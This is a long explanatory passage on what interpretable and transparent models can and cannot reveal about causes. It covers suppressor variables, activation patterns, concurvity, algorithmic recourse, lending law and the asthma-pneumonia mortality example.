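A plot of the outcome against the feature is often enough for the second sentence. A formula that Haufe and others proposed in 2014 for linear models of brain data, the activation pattern, connects it to the model:

pattern of xᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, prediction) / Var(prediction)

This is the slope from regressing the feature xᵢ on the prediction. It measures how much higher xᵢ is, on average, among people whose prediction is one unit higher. In the suppressor example the prediction equals y, so the pattern of x₁ is Var(y)/Var(y) = 1 and the pattern of x₂ is zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also derives a pattern of zero for the suppressor in a classification problem where the two features have correlated noise.

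In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) use the prediction instead of the outcome itself because, they say, a formula based on the outcome would explain the task and not the model.

Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, extend the idea to curves with a method called PatternGAM. They replace xᵢ with the height of its curve, fᵢ(xᵢ), and the prediction with the model's total score, which is the log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome:

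Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), score) / Var(score)

This number is hard to interpret because curves can have very different scales, so PatternGAM also fits a logistic regression of the outcome on each curve alone. It then redraws the curve as bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ, where bᵢ and dᵢ are the fitted slope and intercept. For a suppressor, bᵢ is close to zero, so the redrawn curve is nearly flat.

This step can stretch, flatten or flip a curve, but it can't turn a straight line into a curved one. Suppose the full model has a straight line for some feature, but the outcome, ignoring other features, is most common at both extremes of that feature. The redrawn line could then be flat despite a strong association. A plot of the raw data would show the association.

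Clark and colleagues applied the method to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, with death as the outcome. They highlight three kinds of feature whose role in the model differs from their association with death. A classical suppressor is uninformative about death on its own, but the model still uses it. A negative suppressor is somewhat informative on its own, but the model uses it in the direction opposite to its association with death. An "indirect cause" predicts death on its own, but the full model doesn't use it.

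Small linear models can reproduce all three. For the negative suppressor, let x₂ = d + 0.5y and keep x₁ = y + d, so the perfect model is 2x₁ − 2x₂. For the indirect cause, use the earlier chain X → M → Y, in which the model predicts 2M, and let X and the noise in M each have variance 1.

| Feature | Weight | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Classical suppressor | −1 | 0 |
| Negative suppressor | −2 | 0.5 |
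| Indirect cause | 0 | 0.25 |

A weight of zero and a positive pattern do not establish that a feature is an "indirect cause". The noisy copy in the example from Ewald and colleagues has both, but it doesn't cause anything.

Clark and colleagues tested PatternGAM on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of artificial images. Gjølbye and colleagues, who used a version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, describe how it works. In the simplest task, each image contains a T-shaped or L-shaped block against a noisy background, and the model has to identify the shape. In some versions the noise is smooth, so background pixels help the model remove noise from the pixels in the shape. Those background pixels are suppressors, and the benchmark counts only the pixels in the shape as important.

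PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual way of reading an additive model. The score was based on how far the importance a method assigned would have to move to reach the right pixels, and it didn't penalise a method for missing some of them. The benchmark counts a weight on a background pixel as an error even if the weight describes the model correctly. So the result is evidence that PatternGAM is better at finding features associated with the outcome, which is a different task from describing the model.

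Patterns don't identify causes either. In the hospital example, the pattern of the dose is 2 in all three worlds because their data are the same. In the diabetes example, the pattern correctly removes breakfast and keeps glucose, but the diabetes causes the high glucose. Martin and Haufe note that such methods amount to fitting one feature at a time, so they can miss information that features carry only jointly, as with the two coin tosses. They propose a variant of Shapley values that handles joint information and isn't distorted by suppressors, but the analyst must supply a causal diagram.

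### Curves that can trade places

When features are related, the data may not determine a single set of curves. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem, known as concurvity. It arises when some set of curves, one for each feature and not all zero, adds up to a constant across the data. An analyst can add those curves to a fitted model, adjust its starting value, and leave every prediction unchanged.

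In one example, x₁ follows a bell curve around zero, x₂ is the absolute value of x₁, and the outcome equals x₂. A model with a straight line for x₂ and a flat curve for x₁ predicts the outcome perfectly, and so does a model with a V-shaped curve for x₁ and a flat one for x₂. The model 10|x₁| − 9x₂ is also perfect, although its two large contributions almost cancel and its curve for x₂ slopes the wrong way. A standard correlation check would not detect that x₂ depends on x₁, because their correlation is zero.

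Siems and colleagues found such cancellation in fitted models too. They trained a forecasting model to split an artificial time series into a daily and a weekly cycle. A version with simple cycles fitted poorly (error 0.385). A more flexible version had an error below 0.005, but its two cycles had a correlation of −0.64 and contained rapid wiggles that cancelled each other out. When they added a penalty for correlation between the components, the wiggles disappeared and the error stayed below 0.005.

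The penalty makes the curves easier to read, but it does so by selecting one of many equally accurate descriptions. It can also leave some dependence between the curves. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to their function with the pair term, using two features with a correlation of 0.9, the resulting curves still depended on each other nonlinearly.

To check for this problem, the analyst can refit the model without the feature and compare both the error on new data and the remaining curves. In the V-shaped example, dropping either feature does not raise the error, because the other can replace it, but dropping both makes the predictions much worse. An accurate statement about the model would therefore describe the pair. Fitting the feature by itself also helps, because a suppressor predicts nothing alone even though removing it from the full model raises the error.

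### Which proxy the model keeps

Many readable models are short because of regularisation, a penalty on large weights during fitting. Suppose two features are identical and their weights must add up to 2. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. Putting all the weight on one feature gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while splitting it evenly gives 1² + 1² = 2, so ridge splits it evenly. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both cases, so its penalty does not favour one feature, the other or a mixture.

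Real features are rarely identical, but they are often proxies for the same thing. A lender's data might include the value of an applicant's car and the average income in their postcode, both of which reflect wealth. The lasso may keep whichever fits slightly better in this sample and set the other's weight to zero. A reader who sees only car value in the model may conclude that postcode has nothing to do with repayment.

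The correlation penalty of Siems and colleagues also tended to make models rely on one of two correlated features. They trained additive models from 40 random starting points on data where the outcome equalled x₁. When x₂ was an exact copy of x₁, models trained without the penalty used both features. Models trained with it tended to rely on only one, with no overall tendency towards x₁ or x₂. When the correlation was 0.9, the penalised models were more likely to rely on x₁, the feature that determined the outcome.

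Resampling shows how easily the model's choice of features could change. The analyst draws rows at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original, and then refits the model. After repeating this a few hundred times, the analyst counts how often each feature appears. If car value appears in 55% of the refits and postcode in most of the others, the description should mention both. For models that depend on a random starting point, varying that point is also useful.

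A term that appears in every refit can still mislead. Refitting would produce the suppressor's weight of −1 each time, and World A's positive slope too, given enough patients.

### Models with different terms and nearly the same accuracy

Breiman called the existence of many different models with almost the same accuracy the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A short calculation shows how much room it can leave. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and suppose the best linear model gives each a weight of 0.5 and has a mean squared error of 1. Moving an amount δ of weight from one feature to the other changes the prediction by δ(x₁ − x₂), so the error rises by

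Var(δ(x₁ − x₂)) = 2δ²(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.95 and we accept an error 1% above the minimum, δ can be as large as 0.32, and the weights can be anything from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.82 and 0.18. If ρ is 0.99, δ can reach 0.71, which gives weights of 1.21 and −0.21. One weight has then changed sign, with an increase in error that few analysts would notice.

The choice of features can vary as well. Zhang and colleagues simulated an outcome from a formula with three of seven features:

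Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

Here X₅ is the square of another feature, X₃, plus a little noise. An additive model with the correct three features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing X₅ with X₃ gave 0.539, and using all seven features gave 0.521. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs, and the noise in the outcome alone accounts for an error of about 0.5. Someone who saw only the model with X₃ in place of X₅ would report that X₃ matters and might never think of X₅.

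As a check, the analyst can fit several models with different features or penalties and keep those whose error is close to the best. The cutoff depends on how much the error varies between runs or test samples, since a difference smaller than that variation isn't a reason to prefer one model. The analyst can then report the range of each coefficient or curve across the remaining models. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing domain experts several such models instead of one, because experts may know facts about the features that can't be learned from accuracy scores. In the simulation, someone who knew that X₃ affects X₅ would see that the two models can be consistent with the same account of how the outcome arises.

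## What changes the prediction and what changes the outcome

Anyone who can run a model can do experiments on it that no doctor could do on a patient. They enter a record, change one input, leave the rest alone and compare the two predictions. Nothing can confound the comparison, because the experimenter sets every input. If the predictions differ, the changed input caused the difference, whether the model is a table of points or a neural network. The experiment does not show whether the same change in the world would affect the outcome.

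### Changing a symptom

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that screens visitors for Covid. Suppose 10% of visitors have the virus, and 80% of those visitors cough, compared with 10% of the others. Of every 1,000 visitors, 170 cough, and 80 of those 170 have the virus. A model that predicts from coughing alone therefore gives visitors who cough a 47% chance of infection and the rest about 2%.

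Changing the entry from "cough" to "no cough" lowers the prediction from 47% to 2%, so coughing is a cause of the prediction. A visitor who takes cough drops before the screening gets the same low prediction but is just as likely to have the virus as before, because suppressing the cough does not affect the infection that causes it.

Sometimes even the prediction doesn't change as the experiment suggests. In the earlier diabetes model, adding 10 grams to the carbohydrate entry while holding glucose fixed multiplies the predicted odds by about 0.2. But a patient who actually eats 10 more grams also has a glucose reading 4 points higher. The higher glucose adds 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to the log-odds and the carbohydrate subtracts 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so the prediction stays the same, and the patient's diabetes doesn't change either.

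Haufe and colleagues conclude that a change can flip a model's prediction without affecting the outcome, because an accurate model may rely on suppressors, like breakfast, and on effects of the outcome, like a cough.

### When a change in the prediction marks a cause of the outcome

Under some conditions, the experiment does reveal causes in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give these conditions for features with two values, 0 and 1, in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*. Their "model intervention effect" is the prediction with the feature set to 1 minus the prediction with it set to 0, while the other features keep their actual values. They average this difference over a dataset, much as a partial dependence plot does.

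They prove that the average is non-zero for the direct causes of the outcome, and only for those, if four things hold:

- The model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features.
- The data are faithful to the causal diagram, with no effects that cancel.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- No variable in the diagram is missing from the data.

Once all the direct causes are fixed, nothing else that precedes the outcome adds information about it, so an exact model does not depend on the rest. The cough breaks the third condition, which is fairly easy to check because it requires only knowing which features come after the outcome. Biologists, for example, know that gene activity precedes the protein it produces, even when they don't know how the genes affect one another.

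The result covers only direct causes, so it misses a feature that acts through a recorded mediator. The average can also be zero for a direct cause that raises the prediction for some people and lowers it equally for others.

When a direct cause is missing from the data, a model assigns an effect to a recorded variable that is either a cause or an effect of the missing one. If fitness is unmeasured, the model assigns an effect to exercise, which improves fitness, and exercising more would help. If smoking is unrecorded, the model assigns an effect to stained fingers, a result of smoking, but cleaning them would not prevent disease. Cheng and colleagues accept both kinds of variable as stand-ins for the missing cause. That makes sense for an expert checking a model against known biology, but not for someone choosing what to change.

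Other features can affect the prediction without being causes or stand-ins. Suppose a hidden infection raises both body temperature and the risk of death, and a hot drink raises the thermometer reading. An accurate model corrects for the drink, so changing its entry changes the prediction. Cheng and colleagues remove such features by testing whether they are independent of the outcome, as the hot drink would be here. But if a drug affects survival only by lowering blood pressure, and hidden frailty affects both blood pressure and survival, the model can give the drug an extra effect that doesn't go through blood pressure. The test wouldn't remove the drug, because the drug is associated with survival.

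In simulations with 10,000 records and no missing variables, the features that changed the prediction matched the direct causes about 93% to 99% of the time. With up to six missing variables, they matched between 84% and 99% of the time. The paper's formula for this score could never give less than 100%, so the figures are probably the share of true causes that the method found, which would leave out any features it wrongly identified as causes.

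The paper also shows how hard the first condition is to meet. On artificial car-insurance data, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) was 98.6% accurate. A severe accident was not a direct cause of the outcome, yet changing "severe accident" from 0 to 1 changed the forest's prediction by 0.17 on average, the fourth-largest effect.

Finally, even when a variable in the model is a cause of the outcome, the model can get its effect wrong. In World A of the hospital example, the dose is a direct cause of the length of stay, but changing the dose moves the predicted stay in the opposite direction from the actual stay.

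### Predictions for a person who had acted differently

An experimenter can always change one entry in a record, but it is harder to work out what the prediction would be if the person had acted differently, because other entries might have changed too. In *From Black-box to Causal-box*, a technical report of May 2025, Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim ask which kinds of model make it possible to answer such questions. They call a class of models "causally interpretable" for a question if any two models in the class that fit the same data give the same answer.

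In their main example, a model classifies a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and smiling raises the cheekbones. In the data, 60% of smiling faces and 30% of unsmiling ones have high cheekbones. Would the model still classify a smiling person with high cheekbones as attractive if that person had not smiled?

The answer depends on whether the cheekbones would still have been high without the smile. If a person's cheekbones when smiling are independent of their cheekbones when not smiling, the chance of this is 30%. If everyone who has high cheekbones when not smiling also has them when smiling, the chance is 30/60, or 50%. We can't distinguish these cases from photographs, even though the model's rule is readable in both, because each photograph shows a person either smiling or not.

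Hwang and colleagues prove that a model built on named features can be used to answer a question about changing one feature only if that feature affects none of the others the model uses. Dropping cheekbones from the face model makes the question answerable. A model that works from the raw image can never be used to answer such a question, since every feature of the face affects the pixels.

Meeting this criterion can reduce accuracy. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, the digit affected whether a bar appeared at the top. The most accurate model used digit, colour and bar, but the researchers could not correctly estimate what it would predict if the digit were changed. They could do so for a less accurate model that used only digit and colour.

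The result also applies to linear and additive models, since they use named features too. However, it covers only questions about the prediction. A model that meets the criterion can show how its classification would change if someone smiled, but not whether other people would find that person more attractive.

### Advice to a refused applicant

These differences matter most when people act on an explanation. The thesis *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a lender that refuses a renovation loan to Mario, a homeowner. Mario might ask why the lender refused him, or what he could do to get a loan in future. The lender might reply that it would have approved the loan if his income had been $10,000 higher. This reply is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar record that the model would accept.

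Someone who wants to contest the decision needs a reason that reflects what the model did. If the model penalised Mario for his country of origin, he needs to know that, even though he can't change it. Advice has to name something he can do, and research on algorithmic recourse studies how to choose that action. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that following the nearest counterfactual explanation can be inefficient or impossible, because an action also affects other features.

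In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that approves a loan if income minus spending is at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so by the formula, earning 0.5 more would be enough. But suppose people spend half of any extra income. The difference then grows to only 0.75, and the lender refuses again. The applicant needs to earn 1 more. If people spend all of any extra income, no raise is enough.

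Even a randomised trial may not show what would happen to a particular applicant. Plečko and colleagues construct two worlds, which we can illustrate with a training course. Without the course, applicants' scores follow a standard normal curve, and they need a score of 1. In the first world, the course adds one point to everyone's score. In the second, someone who would score w without the course scores 1 − w with it. The two worlds have the same distribution of scores without the course, and the same distribution with it. But an applicant who would score 0.5 without the course would score 1.5 with it in the first world and still 0.5 in the second. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that nobody can guarantee that advice will work unless they know the true equations.

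### Advice that improves repayment

All this advice is meant to help the applicant get a loan, but it may not help them repay it. In *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome.

Suppose a lender records C, an applicant's income after bills, and E, a credit rating. Let Y be the applicant's ability to repay, with a value of at least 0 meaning that they will repay in full. Then

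Y = C + U

E = Y + V

where U and V are hidden, independent and standard normal. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, use equations of this form for psychiatric patients who apply for a day out. The best prediction of Y is 0.5C + 0.5E, and the lender accepts anyone for whom it is at least 0. An applicant with C = −1 and E = 0 has a prediction of −0.5, so the lender refuses.

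According to the formula, raising either feature by 1 would be enough. Suppose the applicant can raise the rating by opening dummy credit card accounts, which doesn't affect Y. Raising income does affect Y, and the rating rises with it, so raising income by only 0.5 is enough.

| Action | Prediction | Expected ability to repay |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raise the rating by 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
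| Raise income by 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A method that aims only at acceptance picks whichever action is cheaper, which may well be the dummy accounts. Improvement-focused recourse, the method in the 2022 paper by König and colleagues, instead looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y ≥ 0 after the action | the applicant's record, do(a)) ≥ γ

where γ is the required chance that the applicant will really be able to repay. Raising income by 0.5 gives a chance of only 50%. A chance of 95% requires a rise of about 1.7.

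That last figure depends on knowing the equations. If we have only a causal diagram and there are no hidden common causes, the method can still estimate an average for applicants who match on every feature that the action doesn't affect. Here the action affects both features, so the average covers everyone. It doesn't account for this applicant's rating being better than their income would suggest, and the recommended rise is about 2.6. Without any causal knowledge, the method can't recommend anything.

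Real improvement usually leads to acceptance as well. Let η be the chance of acceptance, t the lowest score the lender accepts, and γ the average score after the action. Accepted applicants score at most 1 and the others at most t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t). If γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%.

The 2022 experiments compared the methods on simulated data with known causes. For a model that predicts programming skill, the methods that aimed only at acceptance recommended adding activity to a profile on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which made almost nobody more skilled. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience, which was more effective but took more effort. The researchers gave this method correct causal knowledge, so the results show the best it can do.

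Gaming can also stop working. If many refused applicants raise their ratings artificially, the ratings become less informative, and a retrained model will rely more on income. It would refuse our applicant again. The 2025 experiments by König and colleagues included a college admissions dataset, for which the researchers assumed a causal diagram. After retraining, acceptance among people who had followed acceptance-focused advice fell by nearly 80%, while improvement-focused advice continued to work. The researchers made gaming easier than improving, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in practice.

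Advice to change a real cause can also fail. In one of their examples, refused applicants have no degree, and none of them is qualified for the job. Getting a degree would make 18% of them qualified, while 55% of the people who already had one are qualified. If a fifth of the new training data comes from applicants who followed the advice, only 43% of the people with degrees in that data are qualified. A model that accepts only applicants with at least a 50% chance of being qualified then rejects everyone with a degree.

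Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, focus on the lender's choice of model instead. In their set-up, the recommended action raises the score most after subtracting its cost, regardless of its effect on repayment. The lender therefore chooses weights that will still predict well after applicants respond. On real and partly simulated credit data, this choice reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. The method requires the lender to know how each action affects the features and repayment.

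### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official interpretation that a lender must disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application, but it doesn't require a specific number. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of a qualifying score. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

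The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who use complex algorithms must also give specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but the requirement comes from the regulation itself. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) said that some of the data these algorithms use "may not intuitively relate" to the likelihood of repayment.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

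Both laws require lenders to explain the decision, but not to tell applicants what would get them a loan or help them repay one. A lender with a transparent model can find the reasons for its decision by reading the model. If the lender also says that living longer at one address would make an applicant a better risk, it is making a causal claim that neither law requires and the model doesn't support.

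### Interventions inside a neural network

Researchers also try to make neural networks readable by studying their activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. They can overwrite an activation and see whether the output changes. This is the same kind of experiment as changing an input, and it can show that a component inside the network drives the output.

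Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability claims should specify the exact quantity the researchers want to know, the interventions that define it, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in one layer predict refusal, that layer contains information about refusal, but an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that the layer is the only mechanism behind refusal, or that it would work against new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

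In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that identifies the effect, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test the main ones or say what would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed. One such assumption is that overwriting an activation doesn't switch on a pathway that the network normally leaves idle.

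Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a dedicated section on assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. An audit of 30 papers also found none, but it used only abstracts and basic details such as titles, which would rarely reveal whether the main text had such a section. The papers in both audits were chosen deliberately, so the results don't show how common the problem is.

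For refusal, a well-supported claim about the network may be all we need, because the network's behaviour is the outcome of interest. When a network predicts events in the world, the outcome of interest is outside the network. Suppose a team trains a network on the hospital records from World A and meets every standard set in both papers. They find the component that carries the dose, rule out all other pathways, and show that one more dose adds half a day to the predicted stay. This is a complete causal account of the network, but it provides no more information about the drug than the regression coefficient of 0.5 did, because the same records could have come from World B or World C.

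## Tracing a surprising result: asthma and death from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Doctors would admit patients at high risk of dying, while those at low risk would recover at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. One method produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

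The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia described a real pattern in the records, although doctors expect asthma, a disease of the airways, to raise that risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without that treatment.

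The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher predicted risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) The team reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. The team knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might contain. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network's predictions might favor sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which also gave asthma a negative weight, but one that anyone could see and change.

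### What the original study assumed

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods using records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. The models predicted well. For each of seven models, no more than two people died among the tenth of test patients it rated safest, about 435 people.

All of these patients had been in hospital, though, and the aim was to decide who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They would have preferred data from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would have been assigned to home. They suggested instead giving the model to a random half of clinicians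 and comparing outcomes between the two groups' patients.

That trial would also show whether using the model improves outcomes. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that accurate predictions don't establish this, partly because clinicians may change the model's recommendations.

The 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule. If intensive care explains the rule, asthma patients are a clear exception to the paper's assumption.

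### Reading the asthma term

In 2015, Caruana, who had worked on the original project, reanalyzed data on the same 14,199 patients with new colleagues. The data had 46 features, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The team fitted an additive model with ten extra terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk.

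According to the paper, the models "are still based on correlation", although their readability makes it "tempting to interpret them causally". Adding or removing features and retraining the model would change some of the other curves.

Even describing the asthma term accurately takes some care, because asthma also counts towards another feature, the number of diseases a patient has, according to the list of variables in Cooper and colleagues. A patient with asthma therefore has one more disease than an otherwise identical patient without it. In the 2015 model, predicted risk rises slowly over the first few diseases, so for many patients the disease count offsets part of the reduction from the asthma term.

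Other odd curves came from the way the hospitals' data were coded. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero, so the flat stretch isn't evidence that differences in this range don't matter. The predicted risk also drops for patients over 100 years old, but there were very few of them, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop isn't real. It makes sense to check the coding and the number of patients before looking for a causal explanation.

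The asthma pattern does not seem to be an error of either kind, because it appeared in several models and has a plausible medical explanation.

### An invented hospital

A harmful condition can appear protective. Suppose, for example, that a hospital gives intensive care to 90% of its pneumonia patients with asthma and to 10% of the others.

| | Risk under ordinary care | Risk under intensive care | Share in intensive care | Observed deaths |
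|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 25% | 6% | 90% | 7.9% |
| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |

The last column is an average of the two risks, weighted by how many patients received each kind of care:

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.9%

0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%

The odds of death for patients with asthma are 0.68 times the odds for patients without it, so a logistic regression of death on asthma has a coefficient of about −0.39. But asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care.

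The example assumes that, among patients with the same asthma status, those sent to intensive care are no sicker than the rest. In practice, doctors tend to send the sickest patients there, which can make a helpful treatment look harmful, as with the drug in World A earlier.

### Mediator or confounder

Researchers often describe this problem as confounding by treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, for example, call such patterns artifacts of confounding. But a confounder of asthma and death would have to cause both, and treatment for pneumonia doesn't cause a history of asthma. In the invented hospital, asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk of death. Care is therefore a mediator:

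asthma → intensive care → death

asthma → death

"Confounding" is the right word if the question is how intensive care affects death. Asthma influences both, so it confounds that comparison.

Removing confounders wouldn't change the sign of the asthma coefficient. If nothing else connects asthma with death, the difference of −3.3 percentage points (7.9% minus 11.2%) is the total effect of asthma, including its effect through care. Asthma lowers the chance of dying in this hospital because it gets patients into intensive care. With care held fixed, the direct effect of asthma is an increase of 13 points under ordinary care and 2 points under intensive care.

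So the regression coefficient can be a correct causal effect and still lead to a harmful decision. A doctor choosing between ordinary and intensive care needs to know how an asthma patient would do under each. For that patient, the risk of death is 6% with intensive care and 25% with ordinary care.

### Risk under current care and risk under a decision

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call the first kind of number a risk "under current care". It applies only if doctors keep treating patients as they did when the data were recorded. In the invented hospital, for a patient with features x,

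P(death | x) = Σₐ P(care a | x) × P(death | x, do(care a))

where the sum runs over the two kinds of care. The model gives the left-hand side, which is 7.9% for asthma. The doctor needs the last factor on the right, which is 25% or 6% depending on the choice. Estimating that factor for each option is called prediction under interventions.

Suppose the hospital interprets 7.9% as a low risk and moves 1,000 asthma patients to ordinary care. Under the old practice, 79 of them would have died, but now 250 do. If the hospital then retrains the model on its new records, the odds ratio for asthma becomes 2.6, and the model rates asthma patients as high-risk. If the hospital sent them back to intensive care and retrained the model again, it would rate them as low-risk. Using a model to guide treatment changes the treatment, which can make the model's predictions wrong. Van Geloven and colleagues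 call this the prediction paradox.

Adding treatment to the model as a feature would work in the invented hospital, provided the model let the effect of asthma differ between the two kinds of care, but it often fails with real data. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a cardiovascular model from New Zealand that includes whether a person takes blood pressure medication. For one 75-year-old woman who takes it, the model gives a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but this is not a reason to advise her to stop taking it. The likely reason for the drop is that people on medication have a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. Fitting the model only to people without medication would give about the same 11%, because those people are healthier.

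Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment each prediction assumes, and use causal methods to adjust for the reasons patients received it. The variables used for this adjustment can differ from the features the doctor enters.

The same gap affects models in everyday use. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) discusses QRISK, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke and helps British doctors decide who should take statins. QRISK doesn't give separate risks with and without statins. Van Geloven and colleagues add that the developers of one version ignored that some patients started statins during the study, so a low score may partly reflect later treatment. More generally, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, warns that models that forecast well under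 usual care can still be unreliable in predicting what would happen under different treatment.

The pneumonia data also included no patients who had stayed at home, so no adjustment could estimate the risk at home without an assumption like Cooper's. Researchers later collected evidence on patients at home. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) used the same 14,199 inpatients to define five risk classes, then tested the classes on several groups of patients. In the group that included outpatients, only seven of the 1,575 patients in the three lowest classes died. This is reassuring, but doctors had chosen who went home and may have kept in hospital anyone they were worried about.

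A later trial randomly assigned 224 patients from the second and third classes to home or hospital. Lin reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that the researchers concluded most such patients can safely stay at home, but cautioned that the trial was too small to detect a difference in deaths. It was certainly too small to settle the question for patients with asthma. According to *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia*, most major international guidelines now recommend combining a severity score with clinical judgement, which lets doctors make exceptions.

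### Other explanations for the asthma pattern

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues give no figures to support it, and none of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive care. Van Geloven and colleagues say only that this explanation is likely.

People with asthma may also be admitted to hospital with milder pneumonia. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia cases are mild and 20% are severe, whether or not the patient has asthma. Mild cases kill 1% of patients and severe ones kill 20%. Hospitals admit all severe cases and everyone with asthma, but only half of the mild cases without asthma. Among admitted patients, 4.8% of those with asthma die, compared with 7.3% of the others. Asthma has no effect on anyone's survival in this example, and everyone gets equally good care. The difference arises because the data contain only admitted patients, and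 admission is a collider, meaning a common effect of asthma and severity.

Van Geloven and colleagues give a similar explanation for studies in which obese heart patients survive longer than thinner ones. Obesity often causes heart disease, so heart patients who aren't obese are more likely to have developed it from some other, more dangerous cause.

*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found a pattern in severe sepsis like the one in pneumonia. After adjustment for other factors, the rate of death over 28 days was 35% lower for patients with stable asthma than for those without asthma (95% interval 3% to 56% lower). These patients were already critically ill, so better access to intensive care is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but selection might if asthma patients reach intensive care with milder illness. Patients having an asthma attack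 had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, though this estimate is very uncertain. The pneumonia data record asthma only as yes or no, so they can't distinguish stable asthma from an asthma attack.

*Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pools studies of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that patients with asthma had 22% lower odds of death than those without, and 27% lower odds among hospitalised patients. Selection would produce a stronger association in hospital, but the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap too much to show a real difference. Asthma medicines might also protect patients, and trials have since tested a common type, corticosteroids, as a treatment for pneumonia itself.

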